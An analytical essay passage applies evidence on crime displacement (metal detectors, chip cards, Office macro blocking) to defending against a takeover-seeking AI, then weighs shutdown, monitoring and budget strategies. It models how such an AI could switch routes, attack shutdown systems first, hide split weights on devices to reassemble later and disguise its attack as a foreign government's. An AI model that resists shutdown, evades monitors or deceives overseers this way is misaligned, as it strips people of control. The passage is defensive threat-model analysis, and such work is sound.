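Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations, kidnappings and sieges. In the long run, stronger embassy defenses led to fewer sieges but more assassinations. Bocchino, in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, reports that terrorists began attacking embassy staff outside the grounds. In the same article, Enders says that terrorists replaced hijackings one for one with other complicated operations. He comes close to the strong conclusion when he says that "Terrorists look for the weakest link" and that a democracy can't defend itself against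 every type of attack. He recommends going after their money, weapons and recruits instead.

If he is right about one-for-one replacement, displacement was complete in terms of the number of attacks. But the method would also attribute to metal detectors the lasting effects of anything else that changed at about the same time, such as the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973.

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven adequate evaluations of policies against it. Five covered airport security, and Enders and Sandler co-wrote three of those. The combined results showed about 6 fewer hijackings per period, usually three months, and about 7 more attacks of other kinds. The average effect across all the findings was −0.96, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.91 to 1.00.

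That interval is consistent with both complete displacement and a useful reduction in terrorism. Lum and colleagues warn that their combined figures are only illustrative, because some of the findings overlap and the findings cover different periods and types of event. The −0.96 is an average across findings, not the change in the total number of attacks.

Landes and Enders could both be right, because they counted different people. Many hijackers of the period were not terrorists. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) found in *Testing a rational choice model* that fewer hijackers tried to divert aircraft to Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. Someone who wanted to get to Cuba could not do it by kidnapping a diplomat, so metal detectors might have stopped such people altogether while terrorists switched to other methods.

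Even among terrorists, the later evidence is mixed. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) looked only at groups that had attacked aviation before airports introduced metal detectors. It found displacement to some types of attack, target and weapon, and diffusion to others.

The number of attacks can also be a misleading measure of harm. According to an article from the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists attacked people instead of facilities, there may have been fewer incidents but more suffering. Displacement could then be below 100 percent if measured in attacks but above 100 percent if measured in casualties.

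### Chip cards and online shopping

Criminals can copy the data on a bank card's magnetic stripe onto a fake card, but a chip is much harder to copy. Britain introduced chip cards with a PIN in the mid-2000s, and criminals responded partly by using their copies in countries that still relied on the stripe. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade association, attributes the fall in counterfeiting since 2008 to the adoption of chips in Britain and later around the world.

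A chip doesn't protect purchases made online, by phone or by post, where a criminal needs only the card's details. Banks call these remote purchases, or "card not present" transactions.

| Year | Counterfeit losses | Remote purchase losses | Remote purchase cases | All card fraud losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m | 1.44m | £618.1m |
| 2017 | £24.2m | £408.4m | 1.40m | £565.4m |
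| 2018 | £16.3m | £506.4m | 2.05m | £671.4m |
| 2019 | £12.8m | £470.2m | 2.16m | £620.6m |
| 2020 | £8.7m | £452.6m | 2.42m | £574.2m |
| 2021 | £4.7m | £412.5m | 2.43m | £524.5m |
| 2022 | £4.7m | £395.7m | 2.22m | £556.3m |
| 2023 | £4.7m | £360.5m | 2.13m | £551.3m |
| 2024 | £3.9m | £412.5m | 2.83m | £592.5m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m | 3.20m | £594.9m |

Counterfeit losses fell by 87 percent over these years, while the number of remote purchase frauds more than doubled. Displacement from counterfeiting can't account for most of that increase, because remote purchase cases rose by about 1.76 million, almost twenty times the fall of about 90,000 in counterfeit cases. People also shop online far more now, which gives criminals more to steal whether or not they can copy a card. The table starts about a decade after chip and PIN arrived, so it misses most of the original shift from counterfeiting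 to remote fraud.

Remote purchase losses fell from £432.3 million to £423.5 million because the average loss per case dropped from £300 to £132. UK Finance credits extra checks on online payments, such as a one-time code sent to the customer. Criminals now trick people into revealing the codes, but they get less from each victim and have to defraud more of them. But the consumer organization Which? thinks the checks deterred card fraudsters only briefly. Losses have risen since 2023, though in 2025 they were still 16 percent below their 2018 peak.

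Thieves can also steal the real card. Losses from lost and stolen cards rose by £13.5 million between 2016 and 2025, while counterfeit losses fell by £32.2 million. If former counterfeiters caused the whole rise, 42 percent of the fall in counterfeit losses moved to this route, leaving a net reduction of £18.7 million. The true share is probably lower, because there were also more cards to lose.

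Other criminals persuade victims to make the payment themselves. When a fraudster poses as a customer's solicitor and supplies new bank details, the bank can check whether the name matches the account. That check doesn't help if the customer intends to pay the fraudster, for example for a worthless investment. In 2020, scams that redirect a payment caused more than half of the losses from payments that customers made themselves. By 2025 they caused less than a quarter, but total losses from payments that customers made themselves had risen by £156 million, while losses from fraud that customers didn't authorise, including card fraud, had fallen by £80 million (not adjusted for inflation). Some of this is probably displacement, but the figures don't show how much of the growth would have happened anyway.

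### Malware without macros

A macro is a small program inside a document. Criminals used to email Word or Excel files containing malicious macros and persuade people to turn the macros on. In October 2021, Microsoft announced that it would block an old type of Excel macro by default. In February 2022, it announced the same for VBA macros, the main type, in files from the internet.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that in the malware campaigns the email security company analysed, the use of macros in attachments fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns that used container files, which hold other files inside them, or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175 percent. The number that used shortcut files rose by 1,675 percent.

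Windows attaches a hidden mark to files that come from the internet, and Office refuses to run macros in marked documents. Container files were attractive to criminals because the container got the mark but the document inside it didn't. A shortcut file could start the malware without any macro.

We can't tell from the percentages alone whether displacement was complete. According to Computer Weekly, the number of campaigns with VBA macros fell from just under 70 to about 21, a drop of about 49. A 175 percent rise in campaigns with the other files would make up for that drop only if there were at least 28 such campaigns to begin with. The count also doesn't measure how many people each campaign infected. An expert quoted in Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Circumvent Microsoft Efforts to Block Macros* (2022) pointed out that the new files trigger more Windows permission prompts, which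 might make the attacks less reliable.

More tellingly, many attackers changed their methods before the old one stopped working. At least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracks had started to use shortcut files since February, while Microsoft was still introducing the VBA block. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Microsoft suspended the rollout in early July and resumed it later that month. Microsoft had good reasons to tell its customers about the block in advance, but this also warned attackers.

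### How often displacement happens

Famous cases of displacement may be unusual, so it is worth looking at how often it happens. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. A single evaluation could contain several tests for displacement or diffusion, and there were 572 tests in all. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing summarizes the results:

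| Kind of change | Tests | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| To another offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| To another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| To another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| To another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concludes that crime prevention usually does not displace crime, and that when it does, the displacement is usually smaller than the gains. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011), Bowers, Johnson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about extra policing in high-crime areas, where the benefits seemed more likely to spread to nearby areas than the crime was to move there.

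This is good evidence against the idea that criminals always move on. But the 26 percent is the share of tests in which displacement appeared, not the share of crimes that moved. Reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains, and evaluators can miss criminals who moved somewhere they didn't look. Diffusion was also more common than displacement overall only because of the tests that looked at movement between places. In the other 300 tests, displacement appeared 28 percent of the time and diffusion 17 percent. Those tests covered changes such as method, target and offence, which are closer to what the weakest-link argument predicts than a move to the next street is.

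### When displacement is complete

How attackers choose a route explains why displacement is sometimes complete and sometimes absent. Suppose success is worth V to an attacker, and a given route takes resources worth c and works with probability p. The attacker expects to gain pV − c from that route. They use the route with the highest expected gain, or give up if no route has a positive one.

Suppose the best route costs 20 and works 90 percent of the time, and the next best costs 40 and works 60 percent of the time. If success is worth 60 to the attacker, it expects to gain 34 from the first route but lose 4 on the second, so closing the first would make it give up. If success is worth 100, the expected gains are 70 and 20, so the attacker would switch to the second route. But that route works less often, so closing the first would still prevent a third of the successes.

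Displacement is therefore complete only if three conditions hold:

- The attacker has one fixed goal and wants it enough to keep trying.
- Another route costs about the same and works about as well.
- The attacker has time to switch.

Defensive measures against terrorism affect the second condition. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes them as aiming to make attacks more expensive or less likely to succeed. A very large V weakens the effect of expense, since an attacker who cares enormously about winning will accept almost any expense, but it doesn't make the second route more likely to work.

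| Condition | Burglar | Terrorist group | AI seeking a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | Usually not, since money can come from elsewhere and tonight's burglary can wait | Fairly fixed, though the group may settle for publicity | Probably, if it wants lasting control |
| An equally good alternative | Often, such as the house next door | Often, since many kinds of attack bring publicity | Unclear, and depends on what it needs and what it can do |
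| Time to switch | Plenty | Usually years | Possibly short, if people or rival AIs might stop it |

Burglars seem to fall short mainly on the first condition. They can nearly always find another house, so if they were determined to steal a fixed amount each week, the evaluations would probably have found much more displacement. The terrorist groups that Enders and Sandler studied come closer to meeting all three conditions. Several kinds of hostage-taking could win them attention, and they had years to adapt.

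A takeover-seeking AI would probably be more persistent than either. If only control of the world would satisfy it, it would not settle for a lesser goal, and it would have little reason to give up. Car thieves sometimes avoid cars that have no protection because they wrongly think the cars are protected. A superintelligence would make this mistake less often, because it could often work out exactly which targets were protected.

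The second condition is harder for an AI to meet, because its routes are less interchangeable than a terrorist group's. A kidnapping and a hijacking can both bring publicity, but an AI that loses its repair crews can't replace them with a pathogen. It needs another way to meet the same requirement, and if the defenders have closed every one, it can't switch. A specialist AI might have no good alternative for a given requirement, whereas a full superintelligence probably would.

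A superintelligence might plan a new attack in seconds, but it couldn't make a factory build robots or an official trust it that quickly. If its developers were about to replace it, or a rival AI was close to acting, even a delay of a few weeks could matter. An AI that faced no such deadline could wait for years, as terrorists can.

### What a closed route still buys

Defenders should therefore expect a determined superintelligence to switch routes. Its second choice may still be slower, more resource-intensive or more visible than its first, and any of these can lower its chance of success.

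Suppose the second route would work 90 percent of the time, like the first, but takes six months longer to prepare. If people have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering the AI and shutting it down, it has a 74 percent chance (0.95⁶) of surviving the extra six months. Closing the first route therefore lowers its chance of success from 90 to 66 percent. If nobody is looking for the AI, or nobody can shut it down, closing the route only delays the attempt by six months.

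Extra cost matters mostly when it raises the risk of detection. An AI could easily pay $10 million more for a laboratory, but it might have to move the money through a bank and hire staff who would ask questions.

The AI could avoid the delay by preparing several routes from the start, as the malware groups did when they adopted new file types before they had to, but each preparation might expose it. If people have an independent 10 percent chance of noticing each one, an AI that prepares five routes has a 41 percent chance of exposure. Closing routes unpredictably could make the AI prepare more of them, while announcing closures long in advance, as Microsoft did, would let it prepare only the ones that will stay open.

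Closing a route could also lead to more deaths if the AI's second choice is more harmful than its first. For example, an AI that would have preferred to gain power by persuading officials might release a pathogen if they stopped listening to it. Closing the route shouldn't raise the chance of a takeover, though, unless the AI has misjudged its options, because its first choice is the one it thinks is most likely to succeed.

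## Adding defenses aimed at the AI itself

An AI that finds one route closed may switch to another, but it has to run on computers whichever route it takes. A defense aimed at the AI detects it, deprives it of something it needs or shuts it down, whatever it is trying to do. A company that catches a hostile AI in January prevents both the pathogen the AI would have released in June and the blackmail it would have tried if the pathogen had failed. The fourth premise of the weakest-link argument, that nothing stops the attacker once it is under way, is true only if these defenses fail.

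### Multiplying the whole tree

Let T be the chance that the AI would take over without such a measure, and s the chance that the measure stops it in time. If the two are independent, then

chance of takeover = (1 − s)T

In the earlier tree, with three requirements and four routes to each, T was 44 percent. A measure that works half the time cuts T to 22 percent, whichever of the twelve routes are open.

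Defenses aimed at the AI itself help most where the weakest-link argument is strongest. When any one of the twelve routes was enough for takeover, hardening four of them lowered the AI's chance only from 99 to 96 percent. A measure that stops the AI half the time lowers that chance from 99 to 49 percent. It also works against routes missing from the tree. An overlooked route that bypassed all three requirements, open with probability 0.3, would raise the AI's original 44 percent chance to 61 percent, and the measure would lower that to 30 percent.

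Avoiding shutdown is already one of the three requirements in the tree, so a better way of shutting the AI down may belong under that requirement rather than as a separate defense. Halving the AI's chance of avoiding shutdown, from 76 to 38 percent, also gives an overall chance of 22 percent. But counting the same shutdown system in both places would wrongly give 11 percent.

The formula also overstates the benefit of a measure that works mainly on weak AIs. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be weak, with a 20 percent chance of takeover, or strong, with a 68 percent chance. The average is still 44 percent. A measure that stops 80 percent of the weak ones and 20 percent of the strong ones works half the time, but it leaves a 29 percent chance of takeover rather than the 22 percent the formula gives.

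### What each kind needs in order to work

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, robots, factories and power. If an AI does need all five, defenders could end its global operation by removing any one of them. The paper adds that some of the five might be enough on their own for an AI to survive in one region.

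| Measure | What it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the AI | Visible signs, few false alarms and somebody to respond | Has worked on some present-day AI agents |
| Cutting its computing power | Control of the machines it runs on | Routine for ordinary programs, unproven against an AI that has prepared for it |
| Cutting its money | Banks that can tell who is really paying | Routine against human criminals, unproven against an AI with human helpers |
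| Cutting its network access | Control of its connections, including any it sets up itself | Routine for one building, only proposed for the whole world |
| Shutting it down for good | The location of every copy | Proposed for an AI that has spread widely |
| Sending other AIs after it | AIs that are capable enough and stay under control | Proposed |

AISI's security team caught misbehaving AI agents on its own systems, but a far more capable AI might have left fewer traces.

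False alarms limit what defenders can do with a detector. Suppose one AI run in a million has gone rogue, and a monitor flags 99 percent of rogue runs but also 0.1 percent of harmless ones. In a million runs, it would raise about a thousand false alarms and one true alarm. A company could pause and check a thousand runs, but it could not switch off a data center for every alarm.

### RAND's three last resorts

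In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND's Michael Vermeer looks at the hardest case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer considers three proposed measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

The most drastic is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Vermeer thinks this would be a viable option only on four assumptions:

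- The pulse does enough damage. This is highly uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth, and large computing facilities may have similar protection.
- The United States has enough suitable weapons. One explosion produces a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.
- The pulse hurts the AI more than it hurts people. People would lose power and communications, while an AI with shielded robots or backups might carry on.
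- Other nuclear powers don't retaliate, although the launch would look exactly like a first strike.

He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four hold. If the defenders know where the AI is, they would probably do better to cut power to its data center or region.

Shutting down the internet might stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies, though it would not destroy the AI. Vermeer considers three ways to do this. The first is to disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, but the United States would need to control nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably abroad. The second is to turn off the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. That looks easier, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands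 and Japan. However, stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI needs the directory much less than people do because it could use the numerical addresses instead.

The third way is to disconnect the cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to help, though losing the busiest connections would slow the AI down. Any of these shutdowns could also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems, and the people hunting for the AI's copies would have to coordinate without the internet.

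The remaining option is to use specialized AI tools. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI wanted. The other, hunter/killer AI, would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Both would need to be good at breaking into computers, which Vermeer thinks is a safe assumption in a world that has already produced such a rogue AI. It would be harder to make the hunter strong enough to win while keeping it under human control, and he suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. But the hunter could use whole data centers while the rogue AI had to rely on stolen computing power. He considers the tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative.

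Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective solution once an AI has spread around the world, so governments should plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent the situation from arising. This discouraging result is fairly narrow, because he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers or dividing up networks, which he says are likely to be critical to an overall strategy. His findings are therefore a strong reason not to wait until the AI is everywhere, but much weaker evidence that it can't be stopped while it is still in a few places.

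### Working out who is attacking

Before officials can use any of these measures, they have to realize that they are dealing with an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which RAND explored this problem. RAND ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with a total of 50 participants playing the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts.

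In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading through the world's computers and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so they had to identify the attacker before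 acting decisively.

A clever AI could presumably exploit this by making its attack look like the work of a foreign government. Even without deception, the delay could make a shutdown much less likely to succeed. Suppose the AI starts with ten copies and doubles their number every day, and a shutdown independently removes each copy with probability 99.9 percent. On the first day, the shutdown has a 99 percent chance of removing them all. After a week there are 1,280 copies, and the chance is 28 percent.

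Players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was behind the attack. Their suggestions included strengthening the cyberdefenses of vital infrastructure and the military, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could start on these before it knew who was responsible, which reduces the harm from the delay.

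The exercise is good evidence about how officials might reason, but it doesn't test whether their responses would work. Many players were unsure whether the United States could carry out a large shutdown of robots and other connected machines, and Smith and colleagues report that many thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, given how far it had already spread.

### Whether people would pull the plug

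*Takeover Not Required* (2025), which MIRI published as its author's view and not the whole institute's, argues that a hostile AI wouldn't have to seize vital systems because people would already have given it control of them. AI companies are trying to build the system that is best at everything, and businesses connect the best system they can afford to whatever will make them money. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would therefore probably already be running much of the economy.

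Competition puts cautious firms at a disadvantage. In the essay's example, two investment firms use equally good AIs to trade shares. The first has a team that tries to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the second follows its AI blindly. If the AIs trade better than people, the second firm makes far more money, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

The essay's other argument is that people wouldn't agree to a shutdown even though they could physically carry one out. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. An AI emergency would require a much longer interruption, cooperation among rival governments and widespread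 belief in a threat that some experts would dispute. Acting would also get harder with every improvement in AI. For example, if a hospital saved twice as many patients with AI, giving it up would mean letting people die.

This seems to be the strongest objection to relying on a shutdown. But the Edison story is weak evidence for it, because the two-minute blackout had no practical benefit. Governments have accepted drastic interruptions when they believed the danger was real. On 11 September 2001, US authorities grounded all civilian flights within hours, without waiting for public agreement. That decision was easier than an AI shutdown would be, since everyone could see the attacks on television, a single agency had the authority, and airlines knew how to land their planes.

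The objection also applies mainly to shutting everything down at once. If one company's AI misbehaves in one data center, the company can switch it off without the consent of Russia, China or the public. The company might hesitate because of the cost, and the AI might hide its misbehavior, but solving these problems doesn't require global agreement.

### Limits on defending AIs

If people are too slow or too divided to defend themselves, friendly AIs might do it for them. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that these AIs would often fail. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do roughly any intellectual task.) Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the friendly AIs enough to let them act, and the friendly AIs may lack resources. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient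 society would solve these problems.

Barten and Martin count the duty to obey the law as a handicap for defending AIs, since it might prevent one from entering a stranger's computer to delete a hostile AI. If the defending AI broke the law anyway, they can imagine a backlash so severe that it would have to take over the world itself to continue.

These restrictions may matter most in a fast conflict. The LessWrong essay *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* suggests that people whose AIs only followed simple orders, such as to shoot a particular robot, might lose to an AI acting at superhuman speed. Letting friendly AIs run the whole war might work better, but people would then have to trust them with enormous power. Vermeer's doubt about the hunter is the same problem on a smaller scale.

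Byrnes thinks the only feasible answers may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that would not let people correct them. He thinks people are unlikely to carry these out, and warns that doing so imperfectly could be disastrous.

The restrictions on a defending AI's resources and legal powers seem easier to loosen than the one that comes from lack of trust. A government could reserve computing power for defense and pass a law that lets the AI enter infected machines during an emergency, but no law could make people confident that the AI would stop when the emergency ended.

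### When the shutdown becomes the weakest link

A defense aimed at the AI can have a weakest-link problem of its own. To shut an AI down, people have to detect it, identify it correctly, agree to act, carry out the shutdown and find every copy. The AI needs to defeat only one of these steps. If each step independently succeeds 80 percent of the time, all five succeed 33 percent of the time, which would lower the chance of takeover in the original tree from 44 to 30 percent. If officials would agree to act only 10 percent of the time, the shutdown can't work more often than that, however good the monitoring is.

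The AI also has a reason to attack the shutdown system first, because it can't achieve most goals while it is switched off. A second shutdown system that also worked 33 percent of the time, independently of the first, would lower the chance of takeover to 20 percent. But the two systems wouldn't be independent if both needed the same official's approval.

Shutdown switches can also create new vulnerabilities. Some participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise raised security and civil rights concerns about building them into large numbers of networked products, and some suggested making the switches physical. Gruetzemacher recommends that a broken switch leave the machine disconnected. An AI could not then keep its machines running by sabotaging the switch, but it might be easier for anyone to cause an outage.

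Finding every copy may be the hardest step. In Gruetzemacher's example, an AI splits its weights among many phones and other devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news reports that restrictions are being lifted, the program reassembles the AI, which now has information about how its first attempt failed. He therefore distinguishes containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes it. Governments could replace the infected equipment or leave parts of the network off indefinitely, but he doubts they would unless the damage were already close to existential.

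### Preparing before a crisis

Many of these weaknesses come from having to improvise. Vermeer ruled out lengthy negotiations because he assumed the crisis had already begun. If governments had made agreements in advance, he writes, they would have other options, including rapid local and national responses. Participants in all four runs of the RAND exercise wanted a private channel to China, set up beforehand, for discussing a rogue AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian institute Mila have since run for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

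Governments could prepare to shut AI systems down without first agreeing that they will ever need to. *Summary AI governance to avoid extinction* attributes this view to MIRI, which wants an "off switch" made up of the technical, legal and institutional means for a shutdown. Building one wouldn't guarantee that anyone used it, but it would leave people with fewer steps to improvise.

Partial shutdown is a more direct answer to MIRI's essay. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much they disrupt:

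- The mildest affect at most one data center, for instance by isolating a suspicious system.
- The next restrict computing, networks or robots more widely.
- The most severe shut down power and production, which could deprive billions of people of food, water or medical care. He reserves these for a threat that is about to disempower humanity.

The middle class of defenses works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. An AI that had moved onto consumer devices might survive them.

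Some shutdowns could be automatic. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect sections when the frequency strays too far from normal, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. These systems are proven for their own purposes, but Gruetzemacher's versions for AI are proposals, and he recommends them mainly for accidents, such as AIs interacting too quickly for people to supervise. Against a hostile AI, which would adapt to automatic shutdowns, he recommends escalating in steps and keeping each restriction in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

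Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, so he recommends securing food and medicine supplies and adding backup power. A hospital that can run for a week without the internet may not close any of the AI's routes, but it makes cutting the network less deadly, which makes the threat to cut it more believable. Such hardening might deter an AI that was unsure of winning, although one that expected people to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

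Hardening can also give people more time to detect the AI. In the earlier example of a closed route, a six-month delay lowered the AI's chance of success from 90 to 66 percent, even though its second route worked as well as its first.

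## Dividing a limited budget among routes

Defenders who have worked out which routes they could close will still not have enough money for all of them. They can spread their budget over all the routes, concentrate it on a few, or leave some undefended. The best choice depends mostly on how the routes are joined and how much they know about the attacker.

### Spreading the money or concentrating it

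Suppose an attacker needs only one of five independent routes, each open with probability 0.4. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent. The defenders' budget lets them lower the five probabilities by a total of 1.0. Lowering each probability to 0.2 reduces the chance to 67 percent, while closing two routes completely and halving the probability for a third reduces it only to 71 percent.

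Spreading the money works better here because the defenders need all five routes closed at once. They therefore want to maximize the product of the five probabilities of being closed, and when numbers have a fixed total, their product is largest when they are equal.

For the same reason, defenders should usually start with the route most likely to be open. If one route is open with probability 0.8 and four others with probability 0.2 each, the attacker has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one open. Lowering the first route's probability by 0.2 reduces that chance to 84 percent. Lowering one of the others by 0.2 closes that route completely but reduces the attacker's chance only to 90 percent.

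The difference between 67 and 71 percent is small, though, and it depends on every reduction costing the same. If the budget could close three routes instead of two and a half, the chance would fall to 64 percent, and concentrating the budget would be better. This could happen if shutting a dangerous laboratory cost less than guarding it well. The case for spreading the budget is stronger if the last few gaps on each route are the most expensive to close, as they often are in software.

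The advice changes when the attacker needs several things at once. In the earlier takeover tree, with three requirements and four routes to each, the AI had a 44 percent chance. Suppose the defenders can lower the twelve routes' probabilities of success by a total of 1.2. If they spread this evenly, each probability falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the AI's chance of takeover falls to 21 percent. If they apply it all to the four routes under one requirement, they close all four, and the AI can't take over. If the total is only 0.8, the AI's chance is 28 percent when they spread the reduction evenly and 20 percent when they concentrate it on one requirement. So the defenders should choose one requirement and divide their budget among the routes under it.

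The defenders could be wrong about the tree. If the AI does not need the requirement they chose, they will have wasted their whole budget, and the AI's chance of takeover will be 58 percent, compared with 35 percent under an even spread. With these numbers, concentrating the budget is still better unless the defenders think there is nearly an even chance that they have made this mistake.

### Starting with the easiest route

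Those examples treat the routes as independent, but an attacker strong enough for a hard route can presumably manage an easy one too. Suppose there are four routes, which need an attacker of at least strength 2, 4, 6 and 8. The defenders think the attacker's strength is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10.

| Routes the defenders close | Attackers that still succeed | Attacker's chance |
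|---|---|---|
| None | Strength 2 or more | 90% |
| The hardest | Strength 2 or more | 90% |
| The three hardest | Strength 2 or more | 90% |
| The easiest | Strength 4 or more | 70% |
| The two easiest | Strength 6 or more | 50% |
| The three easiest | Strength 8 or more | 30% |

Closing only the hardest route changes nothing, because anyone who could use it could also use the others. Closing only the easiest stops attackers of strength 2 and 3. A defense plan that closed three of the four routes could therefore reduce the risk of takeover by 60 percentage points or not at all, depending on which three it closed.

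The same holds if the defenders can only make routes harder. Suppose they have enough money to add four points of difficulty in total. Adding one point to each route lowers the attacker's chance to 80 percent. Adding all four to the easiest route lowers it to 70 percent but wastes half the money, since the attacker can use the route of difficulty 4 instead. The best plan is to raise the easiest route from 2 to 4 and then raise both routes of difficulty 4 to 5, which lowers the chance to 60 percent. The even spread, which was the better choice with independent routes, is the worst of the three plans here.

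All of this depends on the attacker's strength being uncertain. If it is certain to be at least 8, closing one, two or three routes makes no difference, and the strong conclusion of the weakest-link argument is correct. But the benefit disappears only for someone who is very sure of this. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the AI can get through anything, and otherwise accepts the spread from 1 to 10, should expect closing the easiest route to lower the AI's chance of success from 95 to 85 percent. If they think the chance is 90 percent, the benefit is 2 percentage points, which could still be worth the money when the loss is a takeover. Spending the same money on defenses aimed at the AI might do more, because they reduce the danger from every route.

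The defenders also have to know which route is easiest. If they closed one of the four at random, they would expect to gain 5 percentage points instead of 20. It may therefore be worth paying for people or AIs to attack each route in a test before choosing which one to close.

### Who pays for the lowest dike

Usually nobody controls the whole budget. Hospitals, DNA suppliers and governments each pay for their own defenses, and each has some reason to let others pay instead. Economists call this free riding, and how serious it is depends on how the separate efforts combine.

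A public good benefits a whole community, whoever provides it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount a community gets is the sum of what its members provide. *From weakest-link to best-shot*, by the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contribution. *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2009) retells his example of a circular island where each landowner builds a section of the dike, and the lowest section determines whether everyone floods. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. For example, if several laboratories are looking for a vaccine, the world mainly needs the best vaccine they produce.

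Hirshleifer found that, compared with the ordinary rule, people underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. A neighbour's high section doesn't protect a landowner whose own section is low, while a laboratory can hope that another will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this on volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

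Hal Varian, another economist, applied the three rules to the reliability of computer systems. He compared them to a city's defenses, which might depend on the total work put into a wall, the wall's lowest point, or the highest of several walls. Under the weakest-link rule, the result depends on whoever has the least to gain from extra effort relative to its cost, because the others gain nothing by building higher. A DNA supplier that skips screening saves money and bears only a tiny share of the harm from a pandemic, so it may well be the weakest link. Paying for that supplier's screening, or making it compulsory, could then be more useful than improving screening at suppliers that already do it well.

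One poorly protected firm can also lead the others to stop protecting a shared network. *Blue versus Red*, by Fultz and Grossklags, extends this work to defenders who can either protect the network or insure themselves, for instance by keeping backups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would cost each firm $100,000, full protection costs each firm $20,000 and full backups cost $40,000. If every firm protects itself fully, each pays $20,000 and loses nothing. But if one firm stops at half protection, an attack gets in half the time. If the others also cut their protection to half, each would pay $10,000 for it and lose an average of $50,000 to attacks. They would do better to stop protecting the network and buy backups for $40,000. In this example, protection is worthwhile only if every firm buys at least 75 percent of full protection.

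Backups are a good fallback against extortion or sabotage, but a lasting loss of control has no equivalent. A government that gave up on preventing such a loss because other governments were careless would have few ways to recover from it.

In the tree for takeover, the defenders need to block only one of the AI's requirements. This is a best-shot problem for them, the kind in which people are most tempted to leave the work to others. If one country could keep a hostile AI from powering its machines, every other country would benefit without paying. Defence may therefore be hardest to fund in this case, even though the arithmetic favours the defenders most.

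### When a defender stops contesting

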